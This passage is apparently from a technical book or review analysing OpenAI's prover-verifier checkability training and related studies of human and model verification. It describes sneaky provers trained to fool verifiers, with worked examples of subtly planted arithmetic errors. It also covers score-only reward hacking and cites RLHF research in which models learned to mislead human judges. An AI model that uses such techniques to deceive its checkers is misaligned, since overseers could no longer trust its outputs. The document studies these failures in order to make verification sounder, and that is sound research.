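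Only the solutions carry over from one round to the next. Both models return to their original weights at the start of each round, and the verifier gets the same amount of training every time. This makes the rounds easier to compare. If the sneaky prover needs more steps to fool the verifier in round 4 than in round 1, it can't be because earlier training degraded the prover or because the verifier trained for longer. Resetting the weights also means that the final helpful prover has trained against only one verifier. Earlier rounds affect it only through the solutions that verifier trained on.

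Kirchner and colleagues mainly tuned the shares in the mixture. For the thousandfold gap, they chose shares according to whether the verifier became more robust from round to round. Because they partly selected for rising robustness at that verifier size, a run with shares fixed in advance would be a stricter test. They used the same shares for other verifier sizes without retuning them.

### Training the prover

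Once the verifier is frozen, the prover writes a batch of solutions to each problem, and each solution receives a reward. A solution is a sequence of separate words and symbols, which can't be varied smoothly, so the reward has no gradient with respect to the text. Kirchner and colleagues therefore train the prover with a reinforcement learning algorithm called *proximal policy optimization* (PPO).

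PPO limits how far each update can change the model. It divides a choice's probability under the updated model by its probability under the model that made the choice. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) uses a training objective that removes the incentive to move this ratio outside a narrow band around 1. For example, if the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2, making a successful choice more than 20% more likely in one update doesn't increase the objective any further.

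Another penalty, the KL penalty, grows as the prover's writing drifts from the original model's. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* uses this penalty to stop a model from exploiting errors in the system that scores it. The sneaky prover is trained to find such errors, so a heavy penalty would work against the training. Kirchner and colleagues keep the penalty small and use the same one for their correctness-only baseline, which is the same prover trained with PPO but rewarded only for correct answers.

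In the main runs, the prover's training in each round stops when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier then go into the next mixture. Some other runs last for a fixed 4,000 or 8,000 steps instead. OpenAI says the whole procedure ends at the round in which the sneaky prover can no longer produce incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

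### Three rewards

Kirchner and colleagues tried three ways of turning a verifier's score and a right or wrong answer into a reward.

**Signed relative convincingness (SRC)** compares each solution with the rest of its batch, meaning the solutions that the prover wrote to the same problem in the same role. Let *V*′ be the solution's score minus the batch average. Then:

- if *V*′ > 0, the reward is *V*′ when the solution fits the role and −*V*′ when it does not;
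- otherwise, the reward is −1.

A correct solution fits the helpful role, and an incorrect one fits the sneaky role.

**Correctness-gated convincingness (CGC)** uses the verifier's score *V* as the reward for a solution that fits its role. Any other solution gets a fixed reward of −2, which is lower than almost all of the verifier's scores.

With **the verifier score alone**, the prover's reward for each solution is *V*, whether or not the solution is correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this *iterative Goodharting*, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim for it. The prover is not assigned roles. It trains until fewer than 20% of its solutions are correct, and the next verifier trains on a balanced sample of the solutions it wrote during that training.

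Suppose the prover writes four solutions, A to D, with scores of 2.0, 1.0, −0.5 and −1.5, which average 0.25. A and D are wrong, and B and C are correct. The table gives the rewards for this batch in each role.

| Solution | *V* | *V*′ | SRC, helpful | SRC, sneaky | CGC, helpful | CGC, sneaky | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 2.0 | 1.75 | −1.75 | 1.75 | −2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
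| B (correct) | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 1.0 | −2 | 1.0 |
| C (correct) | −0.5 | −0.75 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| D (wrong) | −1.5 | −1.75 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Under SRC, the helpful prover gets its largest penalty for A, the wrong solution that convinced the verifier. C is correct, but the verifier scored it below average, so it earns the same −1 as D, which is wrong. To avoid a penalty, a solution must be correct and convince the verifier more than the prover's average attempt does.

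This pressure continues even when the prover does well. If four correct solutions score 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7, the first two get rewards of 0.15 and 0.05, and the other two get −1.

SRC breaks both conditions that Theorem 1 relies on. A more convincing solution does not always earn more, because every solution below average earns −1. A solution that fits the prover's role also does not always earn more than one that doesn't. The sneaky prover is told to write incorrect solutions, but in the sneaky column the correct solution B earns −0.75 and the incorrect solution D earns −1. The same can happen in the helpful role, where an incorrect solution that scores 0.3 above average earns −0.3, which is more than C earns.

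Kirchner and colleagues deliberately broke the conditions so that convincing the verifier would take priority over fitting the role. CGC puts the role first and satisfies both conditions, as long as no score falls below −2. But they found SRC the most effective reward for legibility and used it for their main results.

The rewards also differ in how they depend on the centring term in the verifier's loss. SRC subtracts the batch average, so adding 10 to every score for a problem leaves the rewards unchanged. CGC compares raw scores with a fixed −2, so if the verifier scored every solution to some problem 10 points lower, B would earn −9 in the helpful role, and the prover would earn more by getting the answer wrong.

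### Rebuilding the experiment

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat this experiment exactly, because Kirchner and colleagues left out the model sizes and settings such as the learning rate and the strength of the KL penalty. For those settings, they used the company's defaults for training ChatGPT.

Kim and Lee rebuilt the procedure with open models, using Llama-2-7b-chat as the prover and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. The prover had less than five times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the verifier, so the gap in ability was probably much smaller than in OpenAI's experiment. They trained the verifier with a cross-entropy loss and replaced PPO with a simpler algorithm that scores each solution relative to the others for the same problem.

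They made two other changes because training was too slow without them. They gave the sneaky prover the correct answer, so it no longer had to solve the problem before writing a wrong solution. They also divided the scores in each batch by their spread, which keeps the weight of the fixed −1 penalty in SRC steady. Otherwise, the penalty would be heavy when scores typically differ by 0.1 and light when they differ by 10.

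Kim and Lee also changed the penalties in their variant of the game. A solution gets −2 if it misses its role or scores no better than average. A solution that misses its role can then tie with one that fits but can't beat it, which removes the oddity in the sneaky column above.

### Reasons in words and known answers

Checkability training needs a subject in which people can put their reasons into words. Kirchner and colleagues give face recognition as a counterexample. Most people recognise faces easily but would struggle to write down how they know whose face it is, so a prover could give a verifier little beyond the name. The method also needs a limited set of possible final answers, so it suits arithmetic much better than essays.

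The need for known answers is more restrictive. The answers label the verifier's training data and determine which solutions fit the prover's role. Suppose the data wrongly gave the age of Shawna's father as 75. Training would reward the helpful prover for the misreading and the sneaky prover for the correct answer, 45, and the verifier would learn to prefer the misreading. Nothing in the training would expose the mistake, because all of it depends on the same answer.

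A few such errors among 100,000 problems may not matter. But the case for checkable solutions is strongest where people can't easily establish the right answer themselves, and the method can't train on those problems because it needs known answers. Kirchner and colleagues suggest two ways to address this. A prover trained to write checkable solutions in many subjects with known answers might also write them in subjects without known answers, though they trained on only one dataset and did not test this. Alternatively, the verifier could rely on signals that need no answer key, such as whether a model reaches the same answer on repeated attempts.

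Liu and colleagues considered filtering their synthetic problems by agreement between attempts, but GPT-3.5 gave consistent answers only on the easy ones, so the filter would have discarded the problems worth keeping. A model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. *CoVerRL* (2026) addresses this by using one model to solve problems and verify solutions. The majority answer serves as a provisional label, and the model, acting as verifier, filters out answers that are consistent but appear mistaken. This method needs no answer key, but it also lacks the separate, weaker verifier that people trust.

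*Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) uses a small number of known answers to train a verifier. The verifier then judges solutions to a much larger set of unlabelled problems, and the solver learns from the solutions on which the verifier is most confident. This reduces the need for known answers, but no prover is rewarded for fooling the verifier, so the method doesn't test whether the labels would stay accurate against an adversary.

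Checking written proofs is a different problem because there is no final number to compare. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), people at first labelled proofs with the help of a model that pointed out possible errors. The developers then had the model examine each proof many times and check whether the errors it reported were real, which is easier than finding them. In the last two iterations of training, this process replaced the human labellers entirely.

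## What repeated rounds did to the provers and the verifier

Kirchner and colleagues found that within each round of checkability training, the prover learned, in both its helpful and sneaky roles, to write solutions that the verifier scored steadily higher. The helpful prover also solved more problems for most of the round, but lost some of that gain near the end. In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover eventually found wrong solutions that scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, and the round stopped at that point.

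They suspect that the helpful prover slips because one model plays both roles, with a different prompt for each. An update that makes wrong answers more likely under the sneaky prompt can also make them more likely under the helpful one. Kim and Lee saw the same slip when they rebuilt the procedure with small open models, so it isn't limited to OpenAI's models. But they also used one model for both roles, so their run can't show whether sharing a model causes the slip.

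### Exploits took longer to find

With each round, the sneaky prover needed more training steps to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues recorded the step at which fewer than 10% of the sneaky prover's solutions were correct, and that step came later each round.

Although the sneaky prover is rewarded for wrong answers, it keeps giving correct ones until it produces a wrong solution that scores well, because the signed relative convincingness (SRC) reward penalizes some wrong solutions more than correct ones. A wrong solution that scores below the batch average receives a larger penalty than a correct one that scores slightly above it.

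Both models restart from the same weights each round, so the longer search must come from the verifier's new training data, which, as OpenAI explains, stops old tricks from working. In Kim and Lee's run, the search failed in round 4. The sneaky prover went through its training problems eight times without matching the helpful prover's scores, and they ended the training. They had given it the correct answers, so it can't have failed because it didn't know which answers were wrong.

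Kirchner and colleagues saw similar dynamics when they started from models without the extra mathematical training, and when they ran rounds for a fixed number of steps instead of stopping at the first successful exploit. The pattern therefore doesn't seem to depend on either of these details of OpenAI's set-up.

### Fresh attackers

If provers take longer to exploit the verifier during training, that doesn't by itself show that the verifier has improved, because the helpful role may be holding the sneaky one back. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate provers that were only sneaky and set them against the verifiers from training rounds 0 to 4.

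They used three kinds of attacker. The first had the same SRC reward as in training, which isolates the effect of the shared weights. The second had the correctness-gated (CGC) reward, which prioritizes wrong solutions over convincing ones. These two attacks counted as successful when 95% of the attacker's solutions were wrong and its wrong solutions scored as high, on average, as the helpful prover's correct solutions from the same round. The third attacker optimized only the verifier's score. If a high score reliably meant a correct solution, this attacker would solve problems correctly, so the attack counted as successful when the attacker's accuracy fell below 20%.

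The attackers generally needed more training steps against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to exploit. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, no attack on a verifier from after round 0 succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it had a thousandth, the SRC and score-only attackers could find exploits until round 4.

The rise at the thousandth size is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mixture of solutions at that size. They didn't tune it at the hundredth size, so tuning can't easily explain why the verifier was more robust there.

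### Why surviving an attack isn't soundness

These results measure how hard it is to fool the verifier. Soundness requires that no prover in the family can fool it, however many steps the attack takes, and an attack that fails in 8,000 steps might succeed in 20,000. The definition that Hammond and Adam-Day use is stricter because it covers every possible prover.

The tests could also miss exploits that had already happened, because they depend on averages. Suppose the helpful prover's correct solutions have an average score of 2. An attacker finds wrong solutions that score 2 on a tenth of the problems, and its wrong solutions to the rest score −1. Its average is −0.7, so the attack counts as a failure, although the verifier is badly wrong about one problem in ten. The score-only test would similarly miss an attacker that gets 70% of problems wrong and still earns high scores, because the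 attacker's 30% accuracy is above the threshold.

Kirchner and colleagues call their attacks "far from complete" and say there is no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover in the family. All three attackers learn by trial and error from the verifier's scores. A fuller test would add white-box attacks, which use the verifier's internal weights to work out what will raise its score, and other black-box attacks, which see only its outputs.

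The researchers also tested how well the verifier could choose among many solutions. For each test problem, they sampled up to 2,560 solutions from the helpful prover, took equal numbers of correct and wrong ones, and checked whether the solution the verifier scored highest was correct. A random pick would be correct half the time. The verifier has to get only one comparison right when there are two solutions, but when there are 500, overrating just one of the 250 wrong ones can spoil the result. Verifiers from later rounds chose correctly more often. Since half the solutions were always correct, the improvement wasn't simply due to the prover becoming more accurate.

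However, the wrong solutions in this test are the helpful prover's own mistakes, so the test provides little evidence about deception. It also pairs each verifier with the helpful prover from the same round, so it can't show how much of any improvement came from the verifier judging better and how much came from the solutions becoming easier to judge. Either change would improve checkability, which depends on both models.

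### Verifiers that were too small or too large

Checkability training went much the same way when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. Outside that range, Kirchner and colleagues found two different failures.

When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers that wrote badly. One round 0 solution to the problem about Shawna's father begins by repeatedly promising to define useful notations, concepts and naming conventions. It then calculates 3 × 5 as 190 dollars, adds an unexplained 300 dollars, and concludes that "he paid a total of 385 dollars". A verifier this small had probably learned to reward phrases that sound like explanation, and the prover produced them.

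When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became good at solving problems, but its solutions were hard to read and the verifier didn't become more robust over the rounds.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest a reason for each failure. A very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions, however clearly the prover writes them. When the two models are very similar, the sneaky prover may be better able to predict the verifier's mistakes, making it harder for the verifier to become robust. They also concede that better training settings might have prevented both failures. They tuned the settings for only one size, which was inside the range where training worked.

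The unreadable solutions may have another cause. A verifier as capable as the prover can solve many grade-school problems, and if it can tell that the answer is right without the working, the prover gains little by making the working clear. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found roughly this behavior in *Variation in Verification*. They had 15 language models solve problems and judge one another's solutions, without training them for either task. The models often judged a solution by writing their own and comparing the two. In 39.1% of the cases where they rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, their own attempt contained a mistake. But these models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while OpenAI's verifier only gives a score, so the comparison is loose.

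The useful range of verifier sizes probably also depends on the subject. In Zhou and colleagues' study, models' ability to check solutions of medium difficulty rose almost linearly with their ability to solve problems. On hard mathematics, the verifiers' accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute may be enough for problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic but far too weak for harder ones.

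The only other evidence about model size in this kind of training is slight, and it comes from a variant where the prover rewrites another model's solution. Kim and Lee briefly tried a verifier a third the size of their usual one and saw little improvement in how the solutions read.

### Learning the style and not the mathematics

Kirchner and colleagues found that CGC didn't make the verifier steadily harder to fool, although it meets the theorem's conditions and so should have been a better reward than SRC, which doesn't. The sneaky prover needed fewer steps to succeed in round 3 than in round 1, and that number began to rise only from round 5.

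Their explanation is that the two roles drift into different styles. From round 1 onwards, most of the correct solutions in the verifier's training data come from the helpful role and most of the wrong ones from the sneaky role. If the roles also write differently, the verifier can separate correct from wrong by style, without checking the mathematics. This is the same problem as the tell in the 2021 game. The verifier judges its training data accurately, but a sneaky prover can fool it just by copying the helpful style.

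To measure the drift, Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small model, a *discriminator*, to guess which role had written a solution. They trained a new one for every 400 steps of the prover's training and scored it by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it ranks a random solution from one role above a random solution from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Under CGC, the roles stayed easy to tell apart throughout. SRC didn't prevent the drift at first, and the AUC was close to 1 by the end of the first round. But the roles became harder to tell apart in later rounds, and the AUC stayed near 0.5 throughout the last one.

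The rewards may explain this. Under CGC, a sneaky prover avoids the fixed penalty of −2 whenever its answer is wrong, even if the solution is unconvincing. It can therefore learn to give wrong answers before it learns to make them convincing, and in training its accuracy did fall quickly while its scores rose slowly. Under SRC, a wrong solution that scores below average still gets −1, so the prover gains nothing from being wrong until its solution also resembles something the verifier accepts.

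The AUC of 0.5 in the last round may make SRC look slightly better than it is. A sneaky prover that struggles to fool the verifier keeps writing correct solutions for longer, and those will look like the helpful prover's regardless of what the verifier has learned. The evidence against CGC is also inconclusive. Kirchner and colleagues say they may have tuned it badly or stopped too early, and their evidence is that the reward with more drift also gave worse training. A more direct test would be to rewrite all the solutions in one style and see whether CGC then produced more robust verifiers.

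### Training on the score alone

Removing the roles should remove this tell, since one prover then writes both the correct and the wrong solutions. This happens when the prover's only reward is the verifier's score. Once the prover finds incorrect solutions that score well, its accuracy collapses and the round ends.

In later rounds, the prover generally trained for more steps before the collapse. This held for verifiers with anywhere from a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute to the same amount, although at a thousandth the collapse came earlier again in some rounds. The prover also reached higher accuracy before the collapse when the verifier was larger. Up to a hundredth of the prover's compute, larger verifiers needed fewer rounds before they could withstand 8,000 steps without a collapse. Verifiers with between three thousandths and a hundredth of the prover's compute gained most.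 Verifiers as large as the prover gained less, as did those at a thousandth or below, even though Kirchner and colleagues had tuned the mixture of solutions for this method at a thousandth.

The improvement carried over only partly to other attacks. Against SRC and CGC attackers, the verifiers sometimes became more robust from round to round and sometimes didn't. They did get better at picking a correct solution from a balanced set, at least at the one size for which Kirchner and colleagues give the result. Training on the score alone therefore makes a verifier somewhat sounder, but mostly against provers that optimize the score in the same way. This is perhaps to be expected, since this prover produces wrong solutions only by accident, while a sneaky prover is trained to find them.

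### From several mistakes to one

The wrong solutions that fooled the verifier changed a lot over the rounds. In one problem from round 0, John takes three exams in three hours. The first takes 45 minutes and the second takes twice as long, which leaves 45 minutes for the third. The sneaky solution gets all three of its calculations wrong. It adds 45 and 90 to get 110, converts three hours to 150 minutes, and subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33. Another high-scoring solution, from early in round 1, contains almost no calculation. The problem is to find how many glasses of lemonade Alex has left after selling 60% of 120, but the solution discusses why Alex might be selling lemonade and says that women who sell lemonade often have large families.

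A sneaky solution from round 3 is much better made. Tom and Jerry want to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400. They need 2.875 gallons, so they have to buy three and pay $75 each. The solution adds up the areas correctly but gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25. It includes the remark that nobody can buy part of a gallon, rounds up to four, and splits the $200 cost into $100 each. Only the division is wrong, and the remark about part of a gallon is true and reassuring. The error is also easy to miss because 3.25 is close to 2.875, so a reader with only a rough idea of the answer might accept either.

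Kirchner and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the validity of small portions of the sneaky solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds, but the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low, so the flaw was confined to a smaller part of the solution. The later solutions were subtle enough to fool the small verifier, but GPT-4, a much stronger model, could still find the flaw.

Another solution from round 3 made more obvious mistakes. It had to count the days from the start of November to the end of February, but it gave November 11 days, subtracted 11 from 28 to get 14, and later divided 70 by 75 to get 16.67. The verifier scored this one highly too. Errors became subtler on average, but even after several rounds the verifier could miss obvious ones.

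Kim and Lee's sneaky outputs changed in a similar way in the variant where the prover rewrites another model's solution. In one problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, so it lent 168 in total. Before training, the sneaky model calculated 126 books for today, then said this couldn't be right and used 168 as today's number instead. It added yesterday's 42 books again to get 210, and said the verifier would be "absolutely convinced". By round 8, it correctly calculated today's 126 books and stopped there. Every line of that solution is true, but it gives today's number instead of the total. The untrained solver had made the same mistake without being told to deceive.

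Errors can also become harder to catch simply because the model making them is stronger. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models' solutions contained fewer surface-level errors, such as self-contradictions, and that their mistakes more often ran consistently through the whole argument. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by the relatively weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Nobody had trained Qwen3-32B to fool a verifier, and it has fewer than half as many parameters as Qwen2.5-72B.

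## The test with human checkers given 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether checkability training helps people, even though no person judges clarity during the training. They hired contractors to judge solutions and gave them 45 seconds for each.

The solutions were to GSM8K test problems. They came from the untrained prover, from the correctness-only baseline after 3,000 and 7,000 steps of training, and from the helpful prover at the end of each round. The helpful prover had trained against a verifier with a thousandth of its compute. For each prover and problem, the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect solution. In each round, they dropped about a third of the problems because the 128 attempts at each were either all correct or all incorrect.

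Seventy-five contractors judged randomly assigned solutions, with each person receiving equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones from each stage of training. They made 15,983 judgements, a little over 200 per person. Four contractors were excluded because their results looked like guessing. Nobody worked for more than four hours, which limited practice and fatigue. The contractors were paid for finishing the tasks and never learned whether their verdicts were right.

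Contractors were not allowed to use scratch paper, calculators or the internet. The instructions told them to overlook clumsy language, concentrate on the mathematics, and guess from what they had read if time ran out. The instructions also said that contractors might not have time to read everything and that "this is by design".

One sample task asks for the total weight of a 20-pound container holding a frog, a beetle, a toad, a snake and a bird. The frog, beetle and toad weigh 50 pounds each. The snake weighs 10 pounds more than the frog, and the bird weighs 20 pounds less than the frog. The proposed solution reaches the correct answer, 260 pounds, through a long chain of sums that takes about 170 words. It also states that "the pink frog is a green toad". To judge the solution correct, a contractor had to overlook that statement and check the rest within 45 seconds.

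Dropping problems could bias the comparison between provers. As a prover improves, the test loses easy problems that it now gets right every time and gains some that it used to fail every time. The better provers were therefore probably judged on harder problems. This would make any improvement over the rounds of checkability training harder to detect, so a finding of improvement is more credible. But it may also exaggerate the harm done by the correctness-only baseline, which was the most accurate prover.

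### Right answers that people struggled to check

During training, the correctness-only baseline began to solve each question in several ways, which made its solutions longer. The solutions later became largely unintelligible, although the final answers were still correct. At about 8,000 steps, the baseline's accuracy dropped sharply because its solutions had reached the maximum length.

The contractors could reliably tell the untrained prover's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. They were slower and less accurate with the baseline's solutions, making nearly twice as many errors, according to OpenAI. Kirchner and colleagues plot the contractors' accuracy without printing percentages, so this ratio is the clearest summary they offer. Accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not solve reliably, where a check is most useful.

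The slowdown may be larger than measured, because Kirchner and colleagues averaged only the times contractors took to reach correct verdicts. This leaves out anyone who used the full time and guessed wrong. The 45-second limit also caps the times that were averaged.

Later work with language models as judges found similar results. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, training for correctness alone produced the least legible reasoning, which a language model rated 2.1 points below the untrained model's. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) adds some support from human ratings. In its four user studies, participants rated raw reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 as less interpretable than summaries or explanations of it. But both papers report ratings of clarity, whereas OpenAI's contractors had to catch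 mistakes.

### What checkability training recovered

Over the rounds of checkability training, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end they did about as well as they had with the untrained prover's solutions, and the helpful prover solved substantially more problems than the untrained one. (It still solved fewer than the correctness-only baseline.)

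If the checkers' accuracy rose over the rounds and ended level with their accuracy on the untrained prover's solutions, it must have started lower. The training made solutions easier to check than those from earlier rounds or from the baseline, but no easier than those the model wrote before any of this training.

Still, the direction of the change is good evidence that the verifier made a difference. More steps of reinforcement learning made the baseline's solutions harder to check, whereas provers trained with a verifier wrote solutions that were easier to check in later rounds, after more steps of training.

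The contractors' average accuracy also doesn't show whether they accepted fewer wrong solutions or rejected fewer correct ones, and the first matters more for safety. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports wrongly accepted outputs separately for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people are likely to prefer. The human judges had between 3 and 10 minutes. After the training, the rate at which they accepted wrong outputs rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems. The model became more convincing but no better at the tasks. A similar breakdown for OpenAI's contractors would show whether checkability training avoids this.

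The wrong solutions in OpenAI's main study were also the helpful prover's honest mistakes. Its training penalises convincing errors most, so its remaining mistakes should be fairly easy to spot. This is useful to someone who relies on a helpful prover, but it is weak evidence of how people would do against a prover trying to fool them.

### The pilot behind the claim about sneaky solutions

The abstract of the 2024 paper also reports that people became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. This claim comes from an earlier pilot, which was much weaker than the main study.

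| | Main study | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors | 75, less four excluded | 10 |
| Time for each solution | 45 seconds | 1 minute |
| Arrangement | Solutions assigned at random | Earlier rounds shown first, over a month |
| Main source of wrong solutions | Helpful prover's own mistakes | Sneaky prover |
| Change in accuracy over the rounds | Rose | Fell |

Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because its order may have let learning or fatigue affect the results. If the contractors improved with practice, the decline in accuracy understates how much harder the sneaky solutions became to judge. But if they grew tired or bored over the month, accuracy could have fallen without any change in the solutions.

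In the pilot, the same ten people also judged solutions from provers trained only on the verifier's score, again in order, and their accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds. General fatigue should have lowered accuracy there too. But a test with ten people could easily miss a modest decline, and improvement in the solutions could have offset the effect of fatigue.

Even in the last rounds, the pilot's contractors labelled a comparatively high share of the sneaky solutions correctly, so the evidence that these solutions increasingly fool people is suggestive at best. There is fairly strong evidence that the helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge.

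The pilot was also the only test to collect human judgements for a verifier as large as the prover. Kirchner and colleagues dropped the correctness-gated reward after its poor training results, so human checkers never saw solutions from it. The main finding therefore covers one reward, one size of verifier and one set of problems. The main study did not test how the size gap between prover and verifier affects human readers.

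### Checking the text or solving the problem again

Contractors were told that they didn't need to solve the problems themselves, but they still could. In the frog problem, an adult who is quick at arithmetic can add 50, 50, 50, 60, 30 and 20, get 260, and click "True" without reading the solution.

The writing plainly made a difference, so at least some contractors must have been reading the solutions. But the comparison doesn't establish that reading helped them. They might have judged the untrained prover's answers just as well with no solution at all. In that case, the clear solutions neither helped nor hurt, and the baseline's solutions took up time that people could have spent on the sum. The study could have settled this with a group that saw only the final answers, but it had none.

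Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, ran this comparison on harder problems, at about the level of American high-school competitions. Nineteen undergraduates each judged eight answers without a solution and eight with the model's solution, and had about three minutes for each. They were right 83.6% of the time without the solution and 80.9% of the time with it. The gap is about four judgements in 150, so it isn't evidence that the solutions did harm, but there is no sign that they helped either.

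Three small commercial language models judged the same 40 answers. They were right 55.0% of the time when they saw only the answer and had to reply immediately. Showing them the solution raised this to 84.8%, and letting them reason for themselves without the solution raised it to 85.0%. The 55.0% exaggerates their weakness, because Zhu and colleagues chose the items so that about half of these immediate verdicts would be wrong. A written solution seems to help a checker most when it can't, or doesn't, work out the answer itself.

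None of these solutions came from checkability training, and three minutes is much longer than 45 seconds. A hurried adult may need the working more than Zhu's students did. But legible solutions are ultimately meant to help people who couldn't solve the problem however long they had, and OpenAI's study of grade-school arithmetic didn't include such people.

### What a time limit measures

With such easy problems and no deadline, clearer writing could make little difference. OpenAI's 45-second limit is fairly tight. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 undergraduates had no time limit to judge GSM8K solutions, most of which contained planted errors. Those who read ordinary step-by-step text averaged 64.7 seconds per solution, about 20 seconds longer than OpenAI allowed.

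Even with unlimited time, the student volunteers judged only 73.5% of the solutions correctly and located the faulty step in 66.1% of cases. Nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, and most of the students' mistakes were failures to notice errors. This weakens the assumption that anyone can check grade-school mathematics given enough time. However, the volunteers had little reason to be meticulous, so their scores may understate what they could do.

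The deadline also makes longer solutions harder to check. The baseline's solutions were longer and stranger than the untrained prover's, so a contractor who misjudged one may not have understood it or may not have finished reading it. OpenAI's study can't separate these causes. Repeating it with limits of, say, 45 seconds and five minutes would help. If people recovered most of their accuracy with five minutes, the problem was mainly length; otherwise, the reasoning itself was hard to follow.

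A bigger problem is that the test uses hurried people to stand in for people who know less than the model. Hurried people can check any single step but not all of them, so shorter, better-organised writing helps them. It may not help people who don't know the theorem a solution uses, because they may be unable to check the crucial step however much time they have.

### Why small models and people agreed

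Kirchner and colleagues write that the transfer from small models to people surprised them. Their surprise was reasonable, because the verifier never learned from human judgements and, even after several rounds, gave a high score to a solution that treated November as having 11 days. A verifier that misses such errors might well have rewarded writing that no person would find helpful, as the smallest verifier did.

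One possible explanation is that the verifier kept the prover close to the way people write. Both models were first trained on text that included human-written derivations, and the first verifier was then trained on solutions in that style. It was probably more reliable on familiar-looking solutions, so training with it would have favored those solutions from a helpful prover. Training for correctness alone added no such pressure, and Kirchner and colleagues attribute the contractors' difficulties with the baseline's solutions to how different they were from human ones. The penalty for drifting from the original model can't explain the contrast, because it was the same in both kinds of training.

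This explanation, which nobody has tested, would also account for why the helpful prover ended up only matching the untrained prover. If it is right, agreement between small models and people may be weaker in subjects without a settled human style for the verifier to favour.

Other evidence suggests that people and models don't always benefit from the same changes. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues also presented their solutions one step at a time with colour-coded quantities, as annotated pseudo-code, and as a diagram. Students' accuracy rose from 73.5% to between 80.6% and 85.6%, although the reasoning was the same. Zhu and colleagues rewrote solutions as numbered steps, in formal prose or in simpler language. On GSM8K, all three rewrites made model judges worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The two studies tested different changes, so their results don't contradict each other. But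 training a prover with rewards from a small model won't necessarily produce the layouts that help people most.

### Deference and slips

Half the solutions OpenAI's contractors saw were wrong, so always trusting the prover would have been no better than guessing. Outside an experiment, a checker usually knows that the model is mostly right, and knowing this can cause errors. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, with help from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and its first answers were correct on exactly 75% of the questions.

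Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after talking to the model. The model was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by always copying its answer. They moved towards its answer less when it was wrong than when it was right, but this scepticism didn't help enough to make up for the correct answers they rejected.

Recchia and colleagues also showed half the participants arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. This made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but didn't significantly improve accuracy overall. In a second study, participants researched the model's claims online and became more confident in its answers even when those answers were wrong, so more time and sources don't necessarily correct a checker who already expects the model to be right.

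People also make plain slips. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allow for them in an interactive proof. Let *c* be the lowest probability with which a person carries out a check correctly, and let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim survives the check when the person does so. The chance that a false claim survives the check in practice is then at most

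*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

Suppose *c* is 0.98 and *q* is 0.2. A false claim then has at most about a 22% chance of surviving one check and about a 5% chance of surviving two. More checks would reduce this further, but a true claim has to survive every check too. If a slip can cause its rejection, a true claim is guaranteed only a 96% chance of surviving two checks and an 82% chance of surviving ten. A reviewer who wants to keep both kinds of error low can therefore do too many checks as well as too few. Tiredness makes this worse because *c* tends to fall as the review goes on.

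Zhang and colleagues use the formula to compare one big check with several small ones. To verify the product of two matrices (grids of numbers), a person can redo the whole multiplication. This check is exact, so *q* is 0, but if the person does it correctly only 93.8% of the time, up to 6.2% of false claims pass. The person can instead run five quick randomised tests, each of which misses a wrong product at most half the time. If they perform each test correctly about 99% of the time, at most 3.3% of false claims and at least 91% of true claims pass.

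The advantage depends on assumed numbers. The full multiplication also met the targets when Zhang and colleagues halved the mental load they had assigned to it. No people took part, so there is no evidence that real reviewers make mistakes at these rates. Zhang and colleagues also cite, as a warning, earlier experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2020) in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges disagreed widely about individual steps, and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

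Even so, the formula helps explain what a legible solution might do for a person. When the prover restates Shawna's relation to Aliya beside 3 × 3 = 9, the reader can check that line on its own, which should raise *c*. A sneaky prover tries to lower *c* with errors that are easy to overlook, such as the slightly wrong division in the paint problem.

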